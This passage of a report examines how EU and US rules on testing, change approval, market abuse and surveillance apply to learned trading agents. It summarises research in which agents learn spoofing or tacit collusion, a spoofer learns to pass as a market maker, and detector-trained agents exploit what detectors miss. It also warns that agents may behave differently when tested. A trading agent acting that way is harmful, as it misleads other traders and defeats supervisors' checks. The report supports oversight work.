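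Traders are more sceptical about agentic AI, meaning software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out whole tasks on its own. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders aren't neutral judges of this. A policy that only chooses between buying 200 shares and 600 doesn't need relationships with clients, but the worry about rogue agents still applies to it.

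## Testing and approving an algorithm that changes

An EU firm must test and approve an execution algorithm before using it, and again after each substantial update. Updating a hand-coded algorithm usually means editing its code. Retraining can change how an agent trades without changing its code, so the firm has to decide which changes need new testing.

### The EU's requirements

In Articles 5 to 8 of RTS 6, the European Commission sets out what a firm must do before it launches an algorithm. Under Article 5, the firm must have a clear method for developing and testing its algorithms, and a person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. The method must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, complies with RTS 6 and the venue's rules, and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets,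 and the firm must be able to switch it off if necessary.

Unintended behaviour is hard to define for a learned agent because nobody chose its response to each situation. The firm can instead write down limits on the results before testing. For the order of 200,000 shares, it might require that the agent never buys more than 800 shares in a minute and has bought at least 80,000 by 2 p.m. AFM says that checking a complex model's output may be the only way to tell whether it trades properly, so firms may need to test it in every relevant set of circumstances. Firms told AFM that their surveillance would catch any misbehaviour immediately. AFM replied that this doesn't excuse them from preventing it, which is clearly right under Article 5 because testing has to come before deployment.

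Article 6 requires conformance tests, which check that the algorithm works with the venue's matching logic and processes the venue's data correctly. A firm must run them when it joins a venue, when the venue materially changes its systems, and before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm. An agent that buys far too fast during a market panic would pass as long as the venue could process its orders. But AFM's *Algorithmic trading – governance and controls* (2021) found that some firms relied on these tests, or on their pre-trade controls, to show that an algorithm wouldn't contribute to disorderly trading. AFM wants firms to test for this risk explicitly, by checking how the algorithm reacts to conditions that could make a market disorderly.

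Article 7 requires most of the testing to take place in an environment separate from the one where the firm trades. The firm can build this environment itself or use one from a venue, an access provider or a vendor. A learned agent shouldn't be tested in the simulator it trained in, because if it has learned to exploit a mistake in that simulator, the mistake will also help it pass the test.

Some of the best evidence on how firms test comes from the UK, which kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that trade for their own account. Most ran the required conformance tests, and some ran many more than the venue asked for. Simulation testing varied more, with firms inventing stressful scenarios, replaying past crises, or both. The better firms quickly added each new crisis to their test data, while the weaker ones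 used unsophisticated tests or too few scenarios. Some firms had no written testing policy. Those that used third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations.

The FCA's review mostly reports findings for "some" or "many" firms, and it didn't cover brokers' execution algorithms. But it shows that firms can test very differently under the same legal text.

Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before launch on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions, and the number of venues used. Under the recitals, these limits should be cautious and the firm should monitor the algorithm more closely at first, even if it has already worked well on another venue. The FCA found that firms launched algorithms slowly, often with small pilot trades.

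A firm learns less from a small pilot when it is testing an execution agent, because the agent's main difficulty is trading large orders. By the square-root rule of thumb, an order for 2,000 shares would move the price about a tenth as much as the order for 200,000. The agent would also see far smaller values for "shares left" than it would after the pilot. The firm should raise the limit in steps, perhaps to 20,000 shares and then 60,000, and check the results each time.

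The annual stress test in Article 10 checks whether a firm's systems can handle twice the peak message and trading volumes of the previous six months. ESMA accepts that doubling the trading volume is harder to simulate than doubling the messages, and asks for a "reasonable level of assurance" that the systems would cope. Retraining the agent can make the result out of date. A firm whose peak was 40,000 messages a minute would test 80,000, but a new version of the agent that cancels and resends orders three times as often could push the peak to 120,000 long before the next annual test.

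Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it. The depth of the review depends on the size of the change. The firm must also have procedures for telling compliance, risk management and the traders in charge about any change in what its systems do.

### Guidance and rules in the United States

US securities regulators recommend many of the same steps but require few of them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (March 2015) bases its suggestions largely on problems FINRA found in examinations and investigations. It recommends that firms have people other than the developers test the code, use several checks before introducing materially changed code, and keep old versions. For a learned agent, the archive should include the trained weights (the numbers inside the policy), because many versions may share the same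 code.

| Step | EU investment firms | US securities brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Method for development and testing | Rule | General duty to have one; details are guidance |
| Sign-off by a designated person | Rule | Guidance suggests approval procedures |
| Separate test environment | Rule | Guidance, for significant testing |
| Limits at launch | Rule | Guidance suggests a small pilot where feasible |
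| Test at twice peak volume | Rule | Guidance suggests scalable capacity, with no figure |
| Review of material changes | Rule | Guidance |
| Exam for lead developers | None in RTS 6 | Rule |
| Annual review | Rule, covers algorithms and controls | Rule, covers controls |

The guidance still matters, because FINRA's binding rules require brokers to supervise their trading. FINRA says that firms must have appropriate procedures to review and test any algorithm they use, and that some of its investigations ended in settlements. A broker that tested nothing would break the rules, but one that let developers test their own work might comply if it could show that its supervision was reasonable. Following all of FINRA's suggestions doesn't guarantee a defence.

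The US is stricter about the people involved. Since January 30, 2017, staff at a broker have had to pass the Series 57 exam for securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares, or if they supervise that work day to day (National Law Review; FINRA, *Regulatory Notice 16-21*). FINRA reasoned that developers who knew the securities rules would make fewer mistakes, such as failing to check orders for accuracy or sending too many messages (SEC, *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2016).

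The registration requirement applies to a lead developer but not to every programmer on the team. If a broker buys a finished algorithm and doesn't significantly modify it, nobody at the broker has to register as its designer, but whoever monitors its performance must be registered. If the broker commissions a custom algorithm, the employee who directs the vendor must register.

The annual review under the Market Access Rule tests the controls around the agent. FINRA found that some brokers couldn't document what they had reviewed, for example because they had no inventory of the systems and thresholds involved. It recommends checking that hard blocks trigger, and that the limits would stop a mistaken order in different scenarios, such as a large order in a thinly traded share. A broker with a learned agent should repeat these checks after retraining, because the new version may send kinds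 of orders the old one never sent.

### What counts as a material change

RTS 6 refers to a "substantial update", a "material update" and a "material change", but defines none of them. ESMA treats a substantial update and a material change as the same thing: a change that "may alter" how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how much risk it carries or whether it complies with the rules. Its 2026 briefing lists six kinds of change:

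- the logic that determines price, timing or quantity
- execution behaviour, such as order types and slicing
- the instruments, venues or asset classes in which the algorithm trades
- risk controls, including thresholds and alerts
- external dependencies, such as data feeds
- adaptive capabilities, for which ESMA's example is "retraining or modifying machine learning components"

ESMA says that testing is required after every material change, but it introduces the list by saying that it would be good practice to "consider" retesting after such changes. A firm could therefore argue that it need only consider retesting after it retrains an agent. This argument is weak, because firms usually retrain an agent to change its behaviour. A firm that believes a particular retraining changed nothing important would need evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to test the new version, so in practice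 the firm is choosing between a short test and a full one.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations could add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. This could happen over a year of nightly recalibrations, even if each one complies with the firm's own policy.

FINRA's registration rule uses a narrower definition. According to the SEC notice, a "significant modification" is generally a change to the algorithm's code that affects the strategy's logic and functioning. Replacing a data feed generally doesn't count, although it is on ESMA's list. Retraining on the same code doesn't fit the definition either, so an employee who only retrains an agent may not need to take the exam. Changing the reward is different, because changing a strategy's benchmark generally is a significant modification under the notice. A broker would be wise to treat retraining an agent to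 beat VWAP instead of the arrival price as a significant modification too. FINRA wrote this definition to decide who must register, so it doesn't show that brokers can skip testing after retraining. A broker that used it in its testing policy would miss most changes to a learned agent.

In 2023, the AFM asked when an updated algorithm becomes a new one, and whether retraining is enough. It didn't answer, but it noted that the firms it studied regularly updated their models' weights. According to the AFM's *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), firms should define an algorithm, and a material change to one, consistently. Most firms in the FCA's review had a clear definition of a material change, though some hadn't documented it properly. Some firms also checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. This check is particularly useful for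 learned agents, because developers can't tell from the code how much retraining has changed the agent's orders.

### Four ways an agent or its market can change

Suppose the broker freezes its agent's weights for a quarter at a time. Each new version is a material change, so the broker tests and approves the agent four times a year. It can then link every order to a version it has fully tested. This fits RTS 6 easily, but by the end of the quarter the agent's training data are at least three months old.

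If the broker instead retrains the agent every night on the same code, it produces about 250 versions a year. Under ESMA's definition, each could need testing, a review and authorisation. Computers can run many simulated orders between the close at 5:30 p.m. and the next morning's opening, but a manager who has to approve a version every day will probably stop reading the results. Some firms in the FCA's review required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not, which is a good safeguard when changes are occasional but could easily become a formality with nightly retraining.

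A more workable approach is for the designated person to approve the retraining procedure and set a limit on how much a new version may differ from the last fully tested one. An automatic test would measure the difference each night. If it was within the limit, the new version could trade the next day. Otherwise, the previous version would continue to trade until the new one had been fully tested.

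RTS 6 doesn't mention this arrangement. Article 11 partly supports it, because a small change needs only a light review. A supervisor could still object that any retraining "may alter" the agent's behaviour, so someone must authorise every version. The broker's best answer would be good nightly measurements.

Continuous learning in live trading is much harder to reconcile with the rules. If the agent adjusts its weights after every child order, a broker with 300 parent orders a day and 130 child orders for each would create 39,000 versions daily. The broker couldn't test them in a separate environment before they traded, because the learning would happen in the live one. It might argue that the real algorithm is the learning procedure, which never changes, and test that procedure over many simulated days. But Article 5 is about how the algorithm behaves, and the same procedure can produce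 a very different agent after a crash than after a calm week. The AFM also wants safeguards to stop models from drifting into strategies that are profitable but harmful or illegal.

The broker could strengthen its case by keeping the changes very small and restoring the approved weights every night. An agent that can change without limit from its tested version seems incompatible with Articles 5 and 7. A safer option is to let a copy of the agent learn from live data without sending orders. The approved version trades, and the copy replaces it only after passing the tests, which turns continuous learning into periodic retraining. But the copy can learn only from the results of orders that the approved version sent.

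The market can also change while the agent stays the same. If the usual spread in the share widens from one cent to four, that isn't a material change, because ESMA defines one as a modification to the algorithm, system or strategy. Article 5 requires a method that ensures the algorithm keeps working in stressed markets, but it sets no date for checking again. ESMA expects firms to retest their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions that could make those controls ineffective, but it has no similar expectation for the algorithm itself. The annual self-assessment could be months away.

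Testing leaves a gap for learned agents, which may respond badly to spreads they haven't seen in training, while a simple TWAP schedule ignores the spread. Freezing the weights doesn't ensure that live market conditions will match those the firm tested.

### An example of a cumulative drift test

The following test could help a firm notice when small changes add up. It is an illustration, not a legal standard. Neither RTS 6 nor ESMA sets a measure or threshold for cumulative change.

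The firm keeps a fixed set of market scenarios and replays them for each new version of the agent. In each scenario i, the new version orders xᵢ shares and the last approved version ordered aᵢ. The distance between the two versions is:

D = Σ|xᵢ − aᵢ| / Σaᵢ

If D is above 10%, the new version needs full retesting. A real test might use thousands of scenarios, but five are enough to show how the test works. The table gives the number of shares the agent orders in one minute, assuming that each retraining changes the orders by the same amount.

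| Scenario | Approved version | Change at each retraining | After ten retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trading | 400 | +2 | 420 |
| Quiet trading | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Behind schedule near the close | 700 | +4 | 740 |
| Volume surging and price rising | 400 | +14 | 540 |
| Unusually wide spread | 300 | −2 | 280 |

The approved version orders 2,000 shares in total. Each retraining changes the orders by 2 + 0 + 4 + 14 + 2 = 22 shares, ignoring the signs. If the firm compared each version only with the previous night's, it would find a distance of 1.0% or 1.1% every time and never retest. The distance from the approved version is 9.9% after nine retrainings and 11% after ten, so the tenth retrained version fails.

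This works only if the approved version remains the reference until another version has passed full testing. If developers could reset the reference whenever they liked, the agent could drift indefinitely.

The total can hide a large change in one scenario. After ten retrainings, the agent buys 35% more when volume is surging and the price is rising, which is when fast buying could do the most harm. A second threshold of 20% for any single scenario would catch this at the sixth retraining, when the increase reaches 21%.

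If each retraining were equally likely to push an order up or down by these amounts, many of the changes would cancel out, and the average distance after ten retrainings would be about 2.7%. A distance of 11% therefore suggests a steady trend.

A stochastic policy has to be run many times in each scenario. If its orders in one scenario have a standard deviation of 100 shares, the average of 100 runs will typically be off by about 10 shares, almost as much as the largest nightly change in the table. With 10,000 runs, the error falls to about one share. The firm should also compare the range of orders, because an agent could switch from buying 400 shares every time to buying either nothing or 800 without changing its average.

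Risk staff, not the agent's developers, should choose the thresholds and keep the scenarios out of the training data. An agent trained on the scenarios might behave consistently in the test and differently elsewhere. Staff can set the thresholds by running the full tests on a range of past versions and seeing how far a version can move before its results get worse. When a new crisis provides a useful scenario, they should add it and run the approved version through it too, so that the comparison remains fair.

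An agent that hasn't changed will always have a distance of zero, even if the market has changed, so the firm needs a separate check for market changes. It can compare the agent's live inputs with those in the tests. If spreads were above three cents in 1% of the test minutes but in 12% of this month's trading minutes, the firm should add scenarios with wide spreads and test the agent again.

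## When a learned strategy manipulates the market

An agent can pass its tests, stay within every limit on price, size and volume, and still mislead other traders. If its orders make it look as if there are more sellers than there are, the price may fall just as the agent is buying. Nobody has to program this behaviour, because an agent trained to cut costs may learn that a certain sequence of permitted orders moves the price in its favour.

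Spoofing means posting orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. A spoofer who wants to buy might post a large sell order, buy from worried traders who lower their prices, and then cancel the order. Layering is spoofing with several false orders at different prices. In momentum ignition, a trader starts or speeds up a price move, hoping that others will join in, and then trades against them at a better price. All of the trader's orders may execute, so they look much like ordinary trading.

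Cancelled orders aren't suspicious in themselves. The algorithms in Beason and Wahal's data submitted orders for about three times as much as their clients wanted to trade. The law therefore has to distinguish false orders from genuine ones that were cancelled. US law mostly does this by the trader's state of mind, and EU law by the signal the order gives.

### Intent in US law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 amended the Commodity Exchange Act to prohibit spoofing, which it defined as placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) points out that, under CFTC guidance, reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing. A criminal conviction also requires a knowing violation.

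The leading case on a programmed strategy is *United States v. Coscia*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2017. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned software that posted small orders on one side of the order book and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. On appeal, Coscia argued that the law was too vague, because many ordinary orders also cancel automatically. The court answered that those orders trade if their conditions are met, whereas Coscia designed his large orders to avoid trading.

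The prosecution presented trading statistics and testimony. On CME, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08% of the large ones did. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work like a decoy. A learned agent could produce the same statistics, but there would be no such conversation for a programmer to testify about.

Securities law has no separate spoofing offence, so the SEC relies on general provisions. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act bans trading that creates the appearance of active trading or moves the price in order to induce others to trade. Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 ban manipulative devices. A violation requires intent to deceive, although most appeals courts also accept a high degree of recklessness. Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities and requires only negligence. The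 SEC used it against J.P. Morgan Securities in 2020 over spoofing in Treasury securities. For futures, the CFTC's Rule 180.1 bans the intentional or reckless use of manipulative devices.

### Misleading signals in EU law

The basic definition in Article 12 of MAR also covers wash trades. Another passage, on orders, specifically mentions algorithmic and high-frequency trading. It applies when placing, changing or cancelling orders gives misleading signals or secures an artificial price by disrupting the venue's systems, making genuine orders harder to identify, or creating a false signal, for instance by starting or worsening a trend.

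The definition doesn't mention intent. The same article makes a person who spreads false information liable only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false, so legislators evidently chose not to require a mental element for orders. The Commission's list of examples in Regulation 2016/522 describes spoofing and momentum ignition partly by the trader's intentions, but the examples don't narrow the definition.

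Intent is still partly relevant. If a fund really wants to sell 50,000 shares, its large sell order may push down the price, but the order accurately reflects what the fund wants to do. The same order is misleading if the sender would never have let it trade. For a learned agent, the firm can test which case applies by measuring how often the policy leaves such orders in place when they are about to trade, and what it does if they trade.

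Article 12 of MAR defines the administrative offence, for which a national authority can impose a fine. MAR requires the maximum fine for a company to be at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover. A separate law, Directive 2014/57/EU, covers the criminal offence and requires member states to criminalise manipulation at least when it is serious and intentional. National law can be stricter, and it may also require some degree of fault before an authority can impose an administrative fine.

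| Provision | Mental state | Would it cover spoofing that nobody at the firm wanted or knew about? |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing | Intent to cancel | Probably not |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | If the firm ignored an obvious risk |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | No |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Intent; most courts accept severe recklessness | Only in extreme cases |
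| Securities Act, section 17(a)(3) | Negligence | If the firm was careless |
| MAR, Article 12, on orders | None stated | Yes, subject to national rules on fault |
| Directive 2014/57/EU | Intent | No |

### Whether agents learn to manipulate

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presented an early model of a spoofer, using reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to manipulate. In that line of work, the designers supplied the manipulative actions in advance. An agent might also build a manipulative strategy from ordinary actions, which is more worrying.

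*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether a learning algorithm would discover manipulation in an artificial market of 900 simulated traders. Each trader weighed the share's underlying value against its recent trend. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and recombines them, searched for the most profitable series of 800 decisions to buy, sell or wait. After 15 million simulated runs, it settled on buying heavily at the start, waiting while traders following the trend pushed the price up, and then selling to them. The algorithm found this strategy, known as momentum ignition, without any hint of it in the setup.

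The simulated market made manipulation easy to learn. Its traders could give trend-following up to a hundred times as much weight as the underlying value, and every run used the same traders with the same random numbers. The algorithm had in effect memorised one market, and its 800 decisions would be useless in another. Mizuta also ran the whole experiment only once, so it shows that unprogrammed manipulation is possible but not how likely it is.

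Mizuta also replaced the reacting traders with a fixed price history. The algorithm then simply bought when the share was cheap and found no way to manipulate the market, because its trades couldn't move the price. For the same reason, a replay understates the cost of large orders, but a simulator that corrects this also lets the agent learn to mislead the simulated traders.

Byrd's market is more detailed, with 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones who predict prices from the balance of orders in the book. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a neural network to recognise it from sequences of twenty actions. In the test data, the network missed one spoofing sequence out of about 17,000 and raised 36 false alarms. Byrd then added a learning agent whose only goal was profit.

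| Agent | Average spoofing score (0 to 1) | Average daily profit | Average daily result of the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded, honest | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learned, unable to post or cancel limit orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learned, free to post and cancel | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Same, with the detector steering its choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
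| Same, with the detector reducing its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

Once the agent could post and cancel orders, it learned to spoof. Byrd then made actions less likely, or less rewarding, when the detector recognised them as spoofing. The scores fell by about nine-tenths, and the agent still made about forty times as much as the honest ones. Byrd counts this as a success, but the last column shows that the fast traders still lost about fifty times as much as they did alongside the honest program. The agent may have found a legitimate strategy that the honest program lacked, or a way of misleading the fast traders that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

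The simulation also favours the spoofer. The spoofer's orders reach the exchange hundreds of times faster than anyone else's, and the ten fast traders never learn that it is fooling them. Real trading firms would probably notice losses on that scale within days and change their models.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas relied more on real data in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023). They modeled a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell, to find out when the best strategy available to a learning algorithm would include spoofing. The algorithm could post small or large orders on either side, and none of these actions was manipulative on its own. They counted a large order followed immediately by an order on the opposite side as spoofing.

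Whether a market maker learns to spoof depends on how traders react to a lopsided order book. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, orders to buy Apple shares at the market price arrived nearly nine times as often when the book held mostly buy orders as when it held mostly sell orders. The conditions for learning to spoof held for every stock tested, provided the market maker could tolerate holding a large position for a while. Narrower spreads made spoofing less attractive.

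The market conditions are real, but the experiment didn't place false orders in a real market. The basic model assumes that a large order always shifts the balance of the order book and that traders respond as they do to a genuine imbalance. For most of the stocks, the result holds even if the order works only 50% to 80% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it has to work at least 80% of the time, and in some cases 96%.

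In some cases the algorithm does better if its large order is filled, because it can quickly resell the shares at a profit. A prosecutor would struggle to argue that such an order was meant to be cancelled, even if it moved the price. The misleading signal could still be enough to count as manipulation under MAR.

The most recent of these experiments is somewhat reassuring. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent that had to finish with as many shares as it started with, so it could profit only by moving the price. After 500 practice rounds, it made small but statistically significant profits when volatility was low or moderate. At a volatility estimated from Microsoft's shares, no method made a significant profit, not even one given an exact model of the market.

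Even the positive result calls for some caution. In the simulated market, trading ten times as many shares moved the price only about 26% more, a much flatter relationship than the square-root rule of thumb. A flatter relationship leaves more room for manipulation. The reward also supplied part of the strategy that the agent appeared to discover, because it pushed the agent towards buying first. When the experimenters reversed a sign in the reward formula, the agent sold first instead.

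### What this means for an execution agent

Most of these agents could both buy and sell for profit. The agent in the running example only has to buy 200,000 shares, so it has no reason to post sell orders. The broker can block sell orders with a check outside the agent's policy, which prevents the agent from using them to spoof. This control takes little effort, and it works even if nobody recognises manipulation. It is weaker if the broker's agents trade on both sides for different clients, or if one agent trades both shares and futures, because an order in one market can move the price in the other.

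The broker can also encourage manipulation by scoring the agent against the day's VWAP. Suppose the agent buys 190,000 shares at about €50.00, then buys the last 10,000 aggressively. This pushes up the price of the final 300,000 of the day's 2 million shares, including its own 10,000, by 30 cents. The agent's average price rises by 1.5 cents, but VWAP rises by 4.5 cents. Measured against VWAP, the agent has saved another €6,000, while the client has paid €3,000 more. A reward based on the arrival price removes this incentive, because that price is fixed before the agent starts.

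### Coordination without communication

Agents can also move prices together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tacit collusion as the leading concern about learning agents. In tacit collusion, competitors avoid competing without agreeing to. The paper summarises work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), who used reinforcement learning to train simulated speculators with private information about an asset's value. The speculators learned to hold back from trading on what they knew, although competition should have made them trade on it quickly. Holding back kept their information out of the price for longer and earned all of them more than they would have made by competing.

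The speculators reached this outcome in two ways. In some markets, each learned that trading more aggressively would provoke the others to do the same. This happened only when prices weren't too efficient and the speculators' information advantage wasn't too large. In other markets, they all learned the same mistake and traded too timidly, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Because this doesn't depend on the threat of retaliation, it persisted even in efficient markets. However, *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) notes that the market makers in the experiment set prices by a fixed rule. Real market makers would adapt too, and might compete away some of the profit.

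Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found similar behaviour in execution agents. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, and neither could see the other's orders or holdings. If they compete, each sells early to get ahead of the other's effect on the price, and both do worse than if they had sold evenly. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs for 40,000 rounds each. In every pair, both agents had lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium, though not as low as under full cooperation.

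The experimenters then forced one agent to make a first trade that would have been profitable if the other had ignored it. The other agent responded by selling faster over the next four periods. In all 10,000 test cases, this cost the first agent more than it had gained. The punishment cost the second agent almost nothing, although it could have earned more by punishing less.

This is strong evidence of punishment in that market, but the market had almost no random price movement, so each agent could work out the other's trades from the price alone. The extra selling was also tiny, about a tenth of a unit or less in each period, and ordinary price noise would probably hide it. Memory seems to help the agents coordinate. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), an earlier paper by the same authors, found that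 agents with access to past prices reached supra-competitive outcomes more often.

In April 2026, the Dutch regulator AFM warned in *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* that self-learning systems can produce patterns that resemble coordination, without the firms consulting each other or intending it. AFM adds in its longer study that this could widen spreads and raise trading costs. It cites no actual case, so the warning rests on research rather than enforcement experience.

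It is hard to say which rule such agents would break. Every order in the experiment by Koulouris and Campajola was genuine, so none gave a false signal about what the sender wanted to sell. An authority could argue under Article 12 that the agents had secured an artificial price, but it would have to show what the competitive price would have been. Competition law generally requires an agreement or concerted practice. Two sellers who stop competing to sell first may not even do much harm, since their clients get better prices and only the buyers pay more. An effect-based test works well for spoofing but may not cover tacit collusion.

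### The argument that nobody is liable

Spoofing by a learned agent seems to leave a hole in US law. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino for the view that a person who builds a trading program without meaning to manipulate may escape responsibility under US rules. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The law punishes manipulation only if somebody intended it.
2. Software can't have intent in the legal sense.
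3. Nobody at the firm intended the manipulation.
4. Therefore nobody is liable.

The spoofing provision in the Commodity Exchange Act requires intent, but not all market-abuse law does. Recklessness is enough under CFTC Rule 180.1, and negligence is enough under section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act. The rule on orders in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation doesn't mention a mental state. Experiments have repeatedly shown the risk that a learning agent will spoof, so a firm is at least arguably reckless if it lets an agent place orders on both sides of the book, rewards it only for profit and never checks for spoofing. The argument for recklessness gets stronger as more of this research appears.

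The second premise is correct but doesn't help the firm much. Coscia's software had no intent either, so the court examined the intent of the person who had ordered its design. The legal question is what people knew and wanted when they built, launched and supervised the program.

A firm may not be able to claim for long that it didn't know what its agent was doing. Suppose an agent posts 2,000 unusually large orders in a month, three of them trade, and the price usually moves in the agent's favour before it cancels the rest. In the first week, the firm can truthfully say that nobody expected this. If the compliance department reports the pattern and the head of trading leaves the agent running, somebody at the firm now knows that it almost always cancels these orders. A court could infer from this that the firm intends the cancellations. There doesn't appear to be a reported US decision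 on a learned agent, so it is unclear how much knowledge is enough. The firm also can't protect itself by refusing to look, because US criminal law generally treats deliberate blindness as knowledge.

A firm can be liable for poor supervision without being liable for manipulation, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if the first three premises hold. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and the CFTC can enforce it without proving any underlying offence. FINRA's rules impose a similar duty on securities brokers, and the Market Access Rule adds a duty to control orders. In the EU, a firm that deploys the agent without proper testing breaks RTS 6, whatever effect the orders have on the market. The AFM says that firms remain fully accountable for their self-learning models, however complex the technology.

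The original argument still holds in some cases. A US firm that trades futures for its own account and isn't registered with the CFTC may have no supervision duty under Regulation 166.3. If it tested its agent carefully and saw no warning signs, it is probably not liable for spoofing under the Commodity Exchange Act. The exchange could still act under its own rules, which at CME also cover some reckless conduct. This gap in liability is narrow, but traders who lost money because of the agent's conduct may have nobody to recover it from.

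### Proposals for new rules

Mizuta suggests requiring builders of trading agents to prevent the agents from manipulating the market. This duty would apply to people who can change the training, but it is too vague to enforce unless regulators also say which tests are enough. Byrd proposes more specifically that regulators recommend or require a set of detectors to guide the agent as it learns. But training against a detector may also teach the agent what the detector misses. If the firm's surveillance uses the same detector, it will miss the same things.

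Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, argues that the EU's AI Act places more detailed duties on providers of "high-risk" systems than MiFID II places on firms that trade by algorithm, and recommends copying the Act's risk-based structure within trading law, so that riskier algorithms would face stricter rules. Sorting algorithms by risk is difficult. In Byrd's experiment, the harmless agent and the spoofing agent used the same learning method and differed mainly in that the spoofing agent could post and cancel limit orders, so a category such as "reinforcement learning" would treat them alike. It would make more sense to classify agents by what they can do and what the firm rewards. Azzutti also concedes that researchers still poorly understand the concrete threats, so any new categories should be easy to revise.

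AFM considers a future in which agents trade with each other and create further agents. It suggests that every agent able to send orders should have a named person or company responsible for it, and that any agent created by another should have the same regulatory status as its creator. This would identify the defendant, but what the authority has to prove would remain unsettled.

Congress could also extend the spoofing offence to recklessness, which would close the remaining gap in futures but put honest traders at some risk. Market makers know when they post orders that they will cancel most of them, because prices keep changing. If prosecutors didn't have to prove intent to cancel from the start, market makers might post fewer or smaller orders, which would make trading more expensive for everyone else. A duty to test agents for manipulation seems better, because it would require more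 of the people who train agents without changing how the law treats cancelled orders.

### Surveillance

Article 13 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all orders and trading through its systems, including its clients', for signs of manipulation. The monitoring system must be automated and able to replay past orders in enough detail to analyse them. It must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if part of the process is manual. The firm must adapt the system when its own or its clients' strategies change, and review it at least once a year for both false alarms and missed cases. Under Article 16 of MAR, the firm must also report suspicious orders to its national authority without delay, even if its own agent sent them.

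A conventional alert is built around a pattern that investigators already know. It might flag a trader who cancels a sell order of more than 10,000 shares within two seconds of placing it, just after buying. An agent that gets the same effect from forty orders of 300 shares, cancelled after five seconds, won't trigger the alert. The agent may not be trying to hide, since nothing in its training favoured the pattern that human spoofers use. The AFM adds that detection gets harder when algorithms randomise their timing, spread their orders across venues or adapt to monitoring. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) make a similar point about human spoofers, whose orders are hard to find among the vast number of updates to the order book.

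Byrd's detector recognised most of the learned agent's spoofing, although it had trained only on hand-coded spoofing. But both spoofers chose from similar actions in the same simulated market, so the learned one had little opportunity to look different. Byrd also describes work by Wang and Wellman (2020), who trained a spoofer and a detector against each other. The spoofer learned to disguise itself as a market maker.

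Surveillance can instead start from an order's effect on the price. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) trains a network on data from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict how the price will move after new orders, given their size and their distance from the best price. A firm could use a model like this to find orders that its agent cancelled after they had probably moved the price, whatever pattern the orders formed. Many of them would be innocent, so someone would still have to investigate.

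A firm can test its own agents better than any outside observer can, because it can rerun the policy under different conditions. It could put the agent in a simulator where the other traders react to completed trades but ignore the order book. If the agent's cancelled orders save ten cents a share in the normal simulator and nothing in this one, they probably saved money by influencing other traders. The firm should run this test after each substantial retraining, since Article 13 requires surveillance to keep up with changes in strategy.

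None of this would reveal tacit collusion, because each firm monitors only its own orders and its clients'. If two brokers' agents have learned to compete less aggressively with each other, each broker sees only an agent that trades patiently and gets good prices. Only a venue or a supervisor can compare the two agents' trading. The AFM is working with academics at Oxford on models to identify harmful collusion among market-making algorithms, according to FX Markets' *Dutch regulator in new push on algo manipulation*.

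## What an auditor or supervisor can examine

A supervisor who suspects that a learned agent misled other traders must usually rely on records that the firm and the venue made months earlier. EU law requires many such records, but a firm that keeps all of them may still be unable to explain why its agent sent a particular order.

### The evidence EU law creates

The annual validation report is the broadest document. Under Article 9 of the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm must review its algorithms, its governance and approval procedures, its continuity arrangements and its overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II. The risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff, and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, must audit the report, and senior management must approve it. The firm must correct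 the deficiencies.

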